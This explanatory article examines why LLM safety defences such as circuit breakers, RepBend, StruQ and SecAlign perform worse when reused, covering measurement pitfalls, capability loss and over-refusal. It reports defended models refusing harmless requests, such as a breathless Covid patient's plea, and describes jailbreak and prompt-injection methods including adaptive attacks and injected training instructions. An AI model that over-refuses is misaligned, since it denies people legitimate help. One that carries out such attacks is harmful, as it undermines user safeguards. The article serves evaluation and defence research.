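# Why AI safety defences that work in papers can fail when reused

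## What a published defence result measures

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or malware. In a *jailbreak*, a user finds an input that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse. In *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, and the model may follow them against its user's wishes. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run it or retrain it until it stops refusing. A *defence* is a method meant to stop misuse or manipulation of a model by any of these routes.

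Many published defences had impressive results but often worked much less well when people later tried them on other tasks, models or attackers. This happens for three main reasons. Defence training can erase abilities the model had before. Researchers test a defence on a narrow set of attacks and tasks, and the result may not hold outside it. *Selection effects* also distort the evidence, because people choose what to try, report and retest partly by how the results came out.

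### What a defence paper delivers

Most defence papers offer a method, a trained model and two kinds of score. The 2024 paper *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* is typical. Its method alters the internal activity that leads a model towards harmful text. The paper applies this method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights (parameters), by *fine-tuning*, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset. Defence training of this kind usually includes a *retain set* of harmless examples to preserve the model's existing abilities.

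The first score is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that a judge (a person, a rule or a model) counts as successful. The attempts used requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The second score is *utility*, which is how well the defended model still does ordinary, harmless tasks. The utility tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, a set of short conversations. Attack success fell sharply and utility hardly moved. The model's *checkpoint*, its saved weights at one point in training, is also online for others to download and run.

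Some defences screen the model's inputs with a separate detector or add wording to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. In these cases, the download is the detector or the wording.

### Six conditions behind one number

Suppose a paper reports that its defence cuts attack success from 60% to 1%. The researchers sent the defended model 200 harmful requests, each using one of five published attacks, and the judge counted two successes. The result depends on at least six conditions, and reuse can change all of them at once.

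| Condition | In the invented paper | On reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | One chat model with 8 billion parameters | A newer or larger model, with different prompt formatting |
| Attack list | Five published attacks | Anything an attacker thinks of |
| Attacker's budget | One try per request | As many tries as the attacker can afford |
| Harmless tasks | Multiple-choice exam questions | The reader's own work, such as coding or customer service |
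| Judge | One automated classifier | Another classifier, or a person |
| Random seed | One training run, one answer per request | A new training run, or fresh answers for every user |

A defence's results can depend on the base model even when the defence involves no training. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested a defence that paraphrases the prompt, and the results on two models differed so much that the paper recommends testing every defence afresh on the model it will protect. The test used only 20 prompts per model, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The evaluation set-up also affects results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran one well-known attack on a single Llama model and varied only details such as the chat template (the fixed text that marks whose turn it is) and the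 numerical precision of the weights. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it dropped to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

The choice of attacks can change the result even more. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), which compared many attacks and defences, found that one defence on one model, Vicuna-7B, let through 1% of attempts with one attack and 61% with another. A paper that tested only the first attack could have reported the 1% figure in good faith. Most papers run a *static test*, which uses a fixed list of attacks prepared without regard to the defence. Someone who wants to get past a particular defence will study it and adjust their attack to it, which is called an *adaptive attack*.

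Some requests in a "harmful" test set may be harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found questions about how to use adult dating apps in a published set of 160 "harmful" requests. They judged that only one of ten requests in the political activities category would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Including such mild requests raises the "before" figure and rewards a defence for *over-refusal*, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests.

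An attacker with a larger budget can try each request more times. If a request has probability *p* of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, a hundred tries give a 63% chance, which is worse than the undefended 60% in the headline. This assumes that every request has the same 1% chance. If two of the 200 requests always succeed and the other 198 never do, the average is also 1%, but repetition gains the attacker nothing. A test that tries each request only once cannot distinguish between these two cases.

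Drawing several answers to each request can greatly raise the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no jailbreak, drew 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers more random, and counted a request as successful if any of its answers was. By that measure, 83% of the requests succeeded. The researchers who wrote the requests had reported 31% for one try, though with a somewhat different judge.

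Utility scores cover only the tasks that researchers chose to test. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested a defended Llama model on a wider range of tasks than its developers had used. Its MMLU score had fallen from 66 to 55, a loss that some users might accept, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, had fallen from 74 to 5. Utility scores can also miss over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, give the extreme case of a model that refuses everything, which is perfectly safe but useless. A model that over-refuses less severely can still pass exams, because exam questions seldom look dangerous. Over-refusal tests therefore use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as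 how to pop a balloon by stabbing it. Beyer and colleagues found that many defence papers report general ability but leave out such tests.

The reported attack success rate also depends on how accurately the judge identifies harmful answers. Let *a* be the true share of attempts that yield a harmful answer. If the judge flags a fraction *t* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the expected attack success rate is *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). A reported 1% could come from a model that never gave a harmful answer and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, or from a true rate of 5% and a judge that flags only a fifth of the harmful answers and none of the harmless ones.

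Such errors can have trivial causes. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, one judge used a list of refusal phrases typed with straight apostrophes. At least 80 of the 472 attacks it recorded as successful were refusals in which the model had used curly apostrophes. Judges that are language models have subtler problems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 answers that four open-weight models had given under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. That somewhat overstates the problem, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But whether a defence scores 1% or 5% depends on how the judge classifies the doubtful answers.

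A defence can also make the judge's verdicts unreliable. Rando and colleagues note that if a defence filters the model's output with a classifier much like the judge, it will score almost perfectly whether or not it works, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful outputs.

The last item is the *random seed*, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training or test run. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, with different seeds and different amounts of randomness in word choice. The verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Seeds also affect training, whether by the defender or by an attacker who retrains the model. Qi and colleagues broke two published defences in part by repeating the original papers' attacks with new seeds.

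Small test sets also add noise. Beyer and colleagues put the usual size at 100 to 500 requests. If an attack succeeds on 2 of 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. This uncertainty hardly matters for a drop from 60%, and Beyer and colleagues accept that small sets are good enough to detect large effects. But it does matter to someone choosing between this defence and a rival that scored 3%.

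### Checkpoint, recipe and conclusion

Reusing a defence can mean downloading the checkpoint and building on it, applying the training recipe to a different model, or planning research or policy around the general conclusion, for example that training a model's internal activity works better than training it to refuse. Success or failure in one of these uses is weak evidence about the other two.

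A released checkpoint can have a weakness that comes from a mistake in its training data rather than from the defence method. This happened with TAR, a defence meant to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of an open-weight model even after retraining. Its developers mistakenly left many biology texts in the retain set for the first released version, and Qi and colleagues found that changing the prompt format was enough to bring much of the knowledge back. The developers then removed those texts and trained a second version, which had other weaknesses but withstood the same change of format.

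R2D2, an earlier defence, is a model trained against an automated attack called GCG. According to Beyer and colleagues, it holds up fairly well against attacks that, like GCG, try to make the model begin its answer with a set phrase. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. Anyone who downloads R2D2 gets the resistance that its makers measured, but that result doesn't support the broader conclusion that the model resists jailbreaks in general.

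Recipes are the hardest of the three to vouch for because they contain settings tuned on one model, such as how fast to train, which layers to change and how much weight to give the retain set. A good result on that model doesn't show that the same settings will suit another. Finding new ones takes computing time and a set of tests, which a team reusing the recipe may not have.

### Research checkpoints and products

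Gray Swan AI published the checkpoint from the circuit-breakers paper, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Six months after the upload, its file history showed no new weights, only edits to the description. The description is a few lines long, yet the page at one point counted 4,482 downloads in a month, a figure that does not separate developers who build on the model from researchers who want to attack it. The company's 7-billion-parameter sister model, *Mistral-7B-Instruct-RR*, had no new weights ten months after release. AIM Intelligence's *RepBend_Llama3_8B_LoRA*, a checkpoint for a later defence called RepBend, has not changed since it was uploaded.

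Researchers release a checkpoint so that others can check a paper, and few have the time or money to keep training it after publication, so leaving it unchanged isn't negligence. They also tend to work with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters because a university can afford to train them, so many of these checkpoints are built on models from 2023 or 2024. The maker of a commercial chatbot, by contrast, can patch it when a new attack appears and put filters around it, often without telling anyone. Rando and colleagues complain that this makes results on such systems nearly impossible to reproduce.

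There are exceptions. The TAR team replaced its checkpoint, and Meta describes its Meta-SecAlign models, which are trained to resist prompt injection, as ready for commercial use. Readers can fairly hold a model released on those terms to a higher standard.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

The invented 1% could support two different claims. The average-case claim is that the model seldom gives a harmful answer across ordinary use, or across a typical mix of known attacks. The worst-case claim is that no attacker of a certain kind can get a harmful answer at all. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) explains that the first claim does not imply the second, because a failure that happens by accident once in a million times can happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it.

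A worst-case claim needs a *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and can spend. In their paper on open-weight models, Qi and colleagues borrow an example from locksmiths. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), testers attack only the door and front face, so a buyer who worries about the sides and back needs a different class, TL-15X6.

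Few defence papers specify exactly what tools, time and points of entry they assume an attacker has. The gap between the tested conditions and what a real attacker can do is especially wide for open-weight models, because the attacker has a copy of the model and can retrain it, delete parts of it or try again next month. Many failed attacks make a worst-case claim more plausible but don't prove it, since a single successful attack within the stated threat model would refute it.

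Average-case protection is still useful. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training reduces accidental harm even where jailbreaks defeat it, and that evaluators should score protection against accidental harm separately from resistance to jailbreaks. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own customer records can weaken the model's refusals by accident. A defence that prevents this is worth having even if a determined attacker could remove it in an afternoon.

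## Safety training that damages general ability: circuit breakers and RepBend

Most safety training shows a model harmful requests and rewards it for refusing them. Circuit breakers and RepBend change the model's internal activity instead. The two methods are closely related, but in one comparison a RepBend model lost a third of its score on school maths while a circuit-breaker model lost none. The circuit-breaker model instead refused many harmless requests.

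### How the two defences change a model

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called its *activations*, which the next layer builds on. Circuit breakers and RepBend both train the model until harmful text no longer produces the activations it used to. If this works, the model can't continue a harmful answer even if an attacker gets it to start one, and it writes a refusal or gibberish.

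In the method of *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, the developers keep a frozen copy of the model for reference and train a second copy. Each training step has four parts:

1. Both copies read a batch of harmful text, and the training program records their activations at two layers.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This similarity is the defence loss. Negative values count as zero, so training stops pushing once the activations are at right angles.
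3. Both copies read a batch from the retain set. The retain loss is the distance between their activations, which is zero if the second copy still processes the text exactly as the first does.
4. The program adds the two losses, each multiplied by a weight, and adjusts the second copy to reduce the total.

For Llama 3, the defence loss starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with almost none. Both weights reach 5 by the last of the 150 training steps. The run takes 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

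Defences of this kind minimise a sum of the form

*L* = *L*_defence + *λ* · *L*_retain

where *λ* sets how much the developers care about preserving old behaviour compared with removing harmful behaviour.

For RepBend, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, used a sum with four terms:

*L* = ½‖*v*_s‖ − *α*‖*v*_u‖ − *β* · cos(*A*_u) + *γ* · KL

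Here *v*_s is the difference between the two copies' activations on safe text, and *v*_u is the same difference on unsafe text. Minimising *L* keeps *v*_s small and makes *v*_u large. The third term pushes the model's activations on all kinds of harmful requests to be similar, so that it answers them with one standard refusal. The last term penalises changes in the model's next-word probabilities on safe text. The first and last terms make up the retain loss.

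The circuit-breaker loss can't go below zero, but RepBend's −*α*‖*v*_u‖ term has no lower limit, so training can always reduce it by pushing the activations further away. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that RepBend's developers must therefore stop training at the right moment and choose the weights of the loss terms carefully. Yousefpour and colleagues also found that their method was sometimes sensitive to these weights.

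### What a retain set protects

Both methods need a retain loss because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old abilities when it learns something new. This happens because different abilities share weights. The same weights may help a model write instructions for making a weapon and for assembling a bookcase, so changing them to prevent the first can impair the second. The training program can detect this damage only if it shows up on an example in the current training data.

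A model with two weights can show the problem. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at 1, so the input (1, 1) gives 2. Suppose this output is harmful and the defence trains the model to output 0 instead. The retain set contains one example, the input (1, 0) with target 1. This example requires *w*₁ = 1, so the defence requires *w*₂ = −1. Both losses are then zero, and training appears to have succeeded. But on the input (0, 1), which nobody measured, the output has changed from 1 to −1.

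Raising *λ* doesn't help, because the two losses don't conflict and every positive *λ* leads to the same weights. Adding the input (0, 1) with target 1 to the retain set does help, but no pair of weights can then meet all three targets. With squared errors and *λ* = 1, the best compromise sets both weights to ⅓. The harmful output falls only to ⅔, and both harmless outputs fall from 1 to ⅓.

A language model has billions of weights, so some setting of them may well remove the harmful outputs without changing the others, but training won't necessarily find it. Suppose the small model gets a third weight, which multiplies *x*₁*x*₂ and starts at 0. The weights (1, 1, −2) would now remove the harmful output and leave the outputs on the other two inputs unchanged. With the original one-example retain set, however, ordinary gradient descent ends at (1, 0, −1), because it splits the change equally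 between the second and third weights. The output on (0, 1) still falls from 1 to 0.

Real retain sets are much larger and protect many tasks they don't contain, because related tasks use the model's weights in similar ways. How far this protection extends is hard to predict. The circuit-breaker retain set consisted of UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, and XSTest, a set of prompts for testing over-refusal. For Llama 3, the developers also added examples of the model refusing harmful requests. Without these examples, the model resisted attacks better but lost general ability, even though refusals have no obvious connection with the exam questions used to measure that ability.

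### RepBend's maths and written answers

Simko and colleagues downloaded the public circuit-breaker and RepBend checkpoints and ran the same tests of general ability on both. The table compares their results for RepBend on Llama 3 8B with those published by RepBend's developers. Each cell gives the score before and after the defence.

| Test | Form of answer | Yousefpour and colleagues | Simko and colleagues |
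|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | Multiple choice | 65.9 → 64.9 | 63.7 → 60.3 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Multiple choice | – | 81.6 → 81.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | Multiple choice | – | 57.8 → 60.6 |
| TruthfulQA, one true option | Multiple choice | – | 36.2 → 41.0 |
| TruthfulQA, several true options | Multiple choice | – | 51.7 → 60.1 |
| TruthfulQA, written | Written | 60.8 → 62.7 | 46.4 → 2.1 |
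| GSM8K (school maths) | Written | 74.5 → 73.0 | 75.4 → 49.1 |
| Codex-Eval (programming) | Written | 56.3 → 52.4 | – |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In its multiple-choice versions, the test program compares the probabilities the model gives to ready-made true and false answers. In the written version, the model writes its own answer.

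Simko and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, so they had a reason to make RepBend look bad. But their tests didn't penalise every competitor. The circuit breakers checkpoint, also a rival, scored 75.4 on GSM8K, the same as the original model, and 48.2 on written TruthfulQA, slightly more than the original. Chance can't explain the gap in GSM8K scores either. The scores in the RepBend paper are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, and a sample of that size would seldom be off by more than about six points.

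The examples that Simko and colleagues printed suggest that the defence was triggered partway through harmless sums, so the model may not have forgotten its arithmetic. In one example, the model had to add up ants and bugs in a garden. It set up the sum correctly and began to work it out, then produced repeated fragments such as "illet". Its answer to a problem about a hunter's wolves and cougars broke down in the same way, while a third answer, about money spent at an arcade, was correct. Yousefpour and colleagues had printed the same "illet" output as an example of their defence stopping a harmful answer. They described such gibberish as rare, with 3 cases in 320 harmful prompts on Llama 3. Three examples can't show how often the defence caused the wrong answers in arithmetic.

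Simko and colleagues used a standard testing library whose usual accuracy score for TruthfulQA compares wording. An answer counts as correct if it has more in common with a list of true answers than with a list of false ones, so gibberish that resembles neither list counts as wrong. The 2.1% score therefore doesn't mean that the model gave false answers to 98% of the questions. The RepBend developers' list of models includes two that judge TruthfulQA answers for truth and informativeness, so they probably tested written answers too, but scored them differently. Neither paper tests whether the prompts, the scoring or some difference in the checkpoint explains the disagreement.

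The damage also depended on the base model. When Simko and colleagues applied RepBend to Mistral 7B, the model's GSM8K score went from 41.8 to 42.2 and its written TruthfulQA score from 54.2 to 50.3. RepBend's defence loss has no lower limit, which may explain the difference. Yousefpour and colleagues trained Llama 3 for 450 steps and Mistral for only 300, so Llama 3's activations had more time to drift.

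An experiment by Simko and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained Llama 3 with a loss much like RepBend's, except that it stopped rewarding extra distance beyond a set margin. After 1,100 steps the model still scored 73.8 on GSM8K and 45.3 on written TruthfulQA. They also changed how they measured distance and put more weight on preserving next-word probabilities (0.9, against 0.3 in RepBend), so the margin may not fully explain these scores.

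### Why multiple-choice tests can miss the damage

The RepBend model's average score on the five multiple-choice tests in the table rose from 58.2 to 60.6. A researcher who ran only these tests would have concluded that the defence improved the model.

The main reason is that written maths solutions are longer than multiple-choice answers. In a multiple-choice test, the test program supplies all the text, and the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. A written solution to a maths problem might take 100 tokens, each of which depends on those before it. If the defence had a 0.43% chance of derailing the model at each token, about 65% of 100-token answers would survive (0.9957^100 ≈ 0.65), which would lower a GSM8K score from 75 to 49. A test that needs only one token would lose less than half a point. The real errors were surely less regular, but rare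 errors can still ruin many long answers while barely affecting multiple-choice scores.

Multiple-choice scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ability. Simko and colleagues suggest that defended models did better on multiple-choice TruthfulQA because they had learned to reject harmful text, and false statements are often harmful. This helps a model reject false options but doesn't help it write a true answer.

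Yousefpour and colleagues found an even sharper contrast with task arithmetic, one of the methods they compared with RepBend. This method trains one copy of a model on safe data and another on unsafe data, then subtracts part of the second set of weight changes from the first. On Llama 3, it raised the MMLU score from 65.9 to 66.1 but cut the GSM8K score from 74.5 to 3.0. TAR, the defence for open-weight models, had a similar mismatch between the two tests.

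A test of written answers reveals this damage only if it covers the kind of writing that users need. The circuit-breaker developers tested written answers on GSM8K and MT-Bench conversations and reported a loss of less than 1%. For Llama 3, later tests by Simko and colleagues and by Yousefpour and colleagues broadly agree. But Yousefpour and colleagues also tested the public Mistral circuit-breaker checkpoint on Codex-Eval, a programming test, where it scored 19.6, down from 37.2 before the circuit-breaker training. Its GSM8K score rose from 44.5 to 48.0 over the same training. A circuit-breaker version of Mistral that they trained with their own data and settings scored 38.6 on Codex-Eval, so the method doesn't have to damage programming ability.

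### Circuit breakers and harmless requests

The circuit-breaker developers also checked for over-refusal, using 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted gibberish as well as refusal phrases, which matters because the defence can interrupt an answer without producing a refusal phrase. Refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. They reported that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

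A few days after the release, researchers at Confirm Labs reported a much larger increase in refusals. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, the refusal rate on OR-Bench prompts rose from 4% to 38.5% for the Llama 3 checkpoint. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes the full collection as about 80,000 prompts, including harmless ones on sensitive subjects that models tend to refuse.

In the discussion under *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of the researchers reran the WildChat test on 200 conversations and got figures similar to the original ones. This doesn't contradict the OR-Bench result, because few WildChat requests sound dangerous, whereas OR-Bench consists of requests that do. A drug counselling service would soon notice the difference between the original model and the defended one, though a company that offers recipes might never notice it.

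The same researcher suspected that the defended model reacted to single words instead of judging the whole request. The model refused to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". Another participant objected that the model couldn't only be matching words, since it also refused harmful requests without suspicious words, including some in French. That seems right, but a model can understand many harmful requests and still overreact to a word like "law".

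Others in the discussion asked whether refusing oddly worded requests is a fault at all. Few people ask how to install Python without committing a crime. The researcher replied that over-refusal affects how the safety result should be read, because the easiest way to stop more attacks is to refuse more of everything. Some of the fall in attack success may therefore come from a lower threshold for refusing and not from a better ability to recognise harm. (Attacks adapted to circuit breakers are a separate problem.)

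A second test points to the retain set as a cause. Yousefpour and colleagues gave the public Llama 3 circuit-breaker checkpoint 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that are written to look like jailbreaks. It answered 52% of them, compared with 92% for the original model. On XSTest, it scored 86%, compared with 85% for the original. But XSTest had been part of its retain set, so this score shows only that the model still handled prompts it had been trained on.

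Yousefpour and colleagues then trained their own circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 on data that included WildGuardMix, in which some harmless requests are also worded like attacks. This version answered 89% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Its average attack success rate over eight attacks was 8.6%, close to the public checkpoint's 8.0%, so the public checkpoint's extra refusals had added very little safety. They had changed some training settings as well as the data, but the pattern fits the two-weight example.

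RepBend did well on these tests on Llama 3, where the trained model answered 89% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. It did worse when Yousefpour and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google, and retuned only the learning rate and the number of steps. The share of these prompts that Gemma answered fell from 99% to 83%, while its MMLU and MT-Bench scores stayed the same.

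Defences that don't change a model's weights can also have side effects that standard benchmarks miss. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add protective wording to the prompt, using a model that writes by filling in a whole passage over several rounds. With either defence, the model refused less than 1% of standard science, maths and programming questions, but its refusal rate on XSTest rose by 8 percentage points with one and 16 with the other.

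Over-refusal can also be mistaken for safety. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 99% of harmful requests written in code. The model could have decoded the requests and recognised the harm, or it could have been refusing anything in code. Only testing it on harmless requests in the same code could distinguish between these explanations.

### Attempts to avoid the loss

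Simko and colleagues show that a defence can change a model's activations with little loss in its general scores. Their method adds a term that pushes harmless and harmful activations apart, up to a margin. Llama 3 trained with this method scored 74.3 on GSM8K and 45.7 on written TruthfulQA, each about one point below the original model. But they warn that the trained model may produce gibberish if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

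Another approach is to change less of the model. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) looks for the small group of weights most involved in refusing a given category of request, then edits only those. In the paper's own comparison, it refused more harmful requests than any competing method at settings where it refused at most 10% of harmless ones, though that is a generous limit for a product. A developer can save the edited model as an ordinary checkpoint, with nothing extra to run.

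A third approach leaves the model unchanged until a detector finds an attack. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this on several models, including RWKV-6 and Zamba2, whose designs differ from Llama's. The detector flagged all the jailbreak prompts and none of 100 harmless ones. The defence therefore did not change how often the models refused harmless prompts, which was 32% for RWKV-6 and 3% for Zamba2. This approach avoids forgetting because harmless requests go to the original model. However, with only 100 harmless prompts tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, and it could be higher on other kinds of prompts. Any attack that the detector misses also reaches the original model without the defence.

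## Two released models trained to ignore injected instructions: StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign are defences against prompt injection, developed at the University of California, Berkeley and, for SecAlign, also at Meta. Both fine-tune a model to follow instructions from the application that runs it and to ignore instructions in the emails, web pages or other documents it reads. Their developers reported that the trained models were about as useful as before and that hand-written injections almost never worked. Other researchers later tried the defended models on a wider range of tasks and found that they were considerably less useful than before the training. The models also tended to skip harmless instructions that came late in a prompt.

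### How the two defences separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to early payphones, which sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce one of the control tones, so anyone could make free calls by blowing it into the handset. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel.

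StruQ approximates separate channels for instructions and data. Before the input reaches the model, a program puts one marker before the instruction, another before the data and a third where the answer should begin. The markers use tokens that appear nowhere else in the model's input. The program also deletes any text in the data that spells out a marker, and it repeats the search until no markers are left, because deleting one can join the pieces of another.

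The model still has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They leave half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example has a data part, they add an instruction from a different example to the end of it. Half of these injections follow a fake answer that makes the first task look finished. The target answer stays the same in every case, so if the instruction is to write a function that tests for prime numbers and the data ends with a question about dinosaurs, the target is still the function.

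StruQ therefore shows the model only good answers. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this is too weak, because a model can become more likely to write the good answer without becoming much less likely to write the one the attacker wants. SecAlign trains on pairs. For each input with an injection there is a preferred answer, which responds to the real instruction, and a rejected answer, which responds to the injected one. Training minimises

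*L* = −log σ(*β* · *r*_preferred − *β* · *r*_rejected)

where *r* is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is 0.1. At the start the two copies agree, so both values of *r* are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training leaves the preferred answer alone and lowers *r*_rejected to −50, the loss falls to about 0.007. Such a large change is quite possible, because the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. In a test on Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the rejected answers was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

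Every SecAlign training example contains an injection at the end of the data. For models that already follow instructions, SecAlign reuses their existing markers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the instruction goes in the system message and the data in the user message. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the only marker between the instruction and the data is a single space.

### What the original results rested on

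Both teams measured utility on AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 general requests. A version of GPT-4 compared each answer with one from davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons the tested model won. With StruQ, the win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6% on Llama-7B and from 80.0% to 78.7% on Mistral-7B. With SecAlign, it went from 85.4% to 85.9% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

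Both teams tested attacks on the 208 AlpacaFarm requests that come with data. Nearly all the main results come from one injected instruction, which told the model to print a particular word. StruQ's developers presented this instruction in about a dozen hand-written ways, and none worked more than 2% of the time. SecAlign's developers used the three strongest or most representative of these methods, and none ever worked. Neither team claimed complete protection. Chen and colleagues reported that GCG, an automated attack, still succeeded against StruQ in 58% of cases on Llama-7B. The best of three automated attacks succeeded against SecAlign in 8% of cases on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

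SecAlign's developers, Chen and colleagues, also tested it against other injections, using SEP, a collection of about 9,100 requests that each have a different injected instruction. They found that 6.5% of injections at the end of the data worked, and 11% of those at the start, compared with 64% and 55% for the undefended model. This was a large improvement, but the results already suggested that the defence worked best against injections in the position used for training.

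### Relative and absolute utility

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, compared the released checkpoints with the undefended model instead of davinci003, a weaker opponent. A defended model as good as the undefended one should win about half of these comparisons. The StruQ version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 21.6% and the SecAlign version won 36.4%.

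These figures are consistent with the original ones. Suppose that on 85 of 100 requests, davinci003's answer deserves 4 marks out of 10, the defended model's deserves 6 and the undefended model's deserves 8. On the other 15, davinci003 beats both models. Both then have a win rate of 85% against davinci003, but the undefended model wins at least 85 of 100 direct comparisons with the defended one. A win rate measures *relative utility*, which depends on the opponent, so comparisons with a weak opponent may not reveal any difference between two models that usually beat it.

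The answers in the Alpaca training data also came from davinci003, so the defences trained models to imitate the same model that their developers then used as the standard of comparison. Imitating davinci003 does little harm to a base model that has never learned to follow instructions. But Meta had already given Llama-3-8B-Instruct much more extensive instruction training, so imitating an older model could make its answers worse while leaving them good enough to beat davinci003.

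*Absolute utility* compares a model's answers with known correct ones. Jia and colleagues measured it on seven language tasks, such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarising, with 100 prompts per task, and on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They tested two families of checkpoints, one starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the other from the base model, Llama-3-8B. In the second family, the "undefended" version had ordinary instruction training on clean data.

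| Model | Win rate against its undefended version | Seven language tasks (out of 1) | 200 MMLU questions (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | – | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with StruQ | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SecAlign | 36.4% | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | – | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 48.0% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
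| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 55.0% | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The MMLU losses on the Instruct model are larger than they look. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 0.25. The undefended model scored 0.20 above chance, the StruQ version 0.10 and the SecAlign version 0.09, so each defended version lost about half of the above-chance score. However, 200 questions are too few to measure this loss precisely. If the two models' scores were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a drop of 0.10 would run from about 0.005 to 0.195, or from almost none of the above-chance score to nearly all of it. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower because the models answered the same questions. The comparison with chance also assumes that the models always chose an option. A model that sometimes gives no answer can score badly without having lost any knowledge.

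The undefended model's score is also strangely low. In other researchers' tests, described in the previous section, Llama 3 8B scored 64% to 66% on MMLU, so something about this test made the questions harder for every model. The results on the seven language tasks are more reliable. The Instruct model's score fell by 0.11 with StruQ and 0.17 with SecAlign, and with 700 prompts, the margin of error on each drop is at most about 0.05.

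In the lower half of the table, checkpoints trained from the base model lost only 0.03 to 0.05 and won about half of their direct comparisons, much as the developers had reported. The Instruct model was better than the base family on both tests before the defences, but afterwards it was no better on the language tasks and slightly worse on MMLU. Most of the damage seems to have come from the defence training overwriting what Meta's instruction training had added, a case of the catastrophic forgetting that also affects circuit breakers and RepBend.

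Jia and colleagues present these results as contradicting the original claims, which is fair for SecAlign but less so for StruQ. StruQ's developers designed it for base models. SecAlign's developers applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a baseline, and reported that the model's win rate against davinci003 fell from 85.4% to 80.8%. On SEP, they compared each defended model with the undefended one. The StruQ model won 18.9% of the time and the SecAlign model 46.6%, so a reader of their paper would have expected a small loss from SecAlign and a large one from StruQ.

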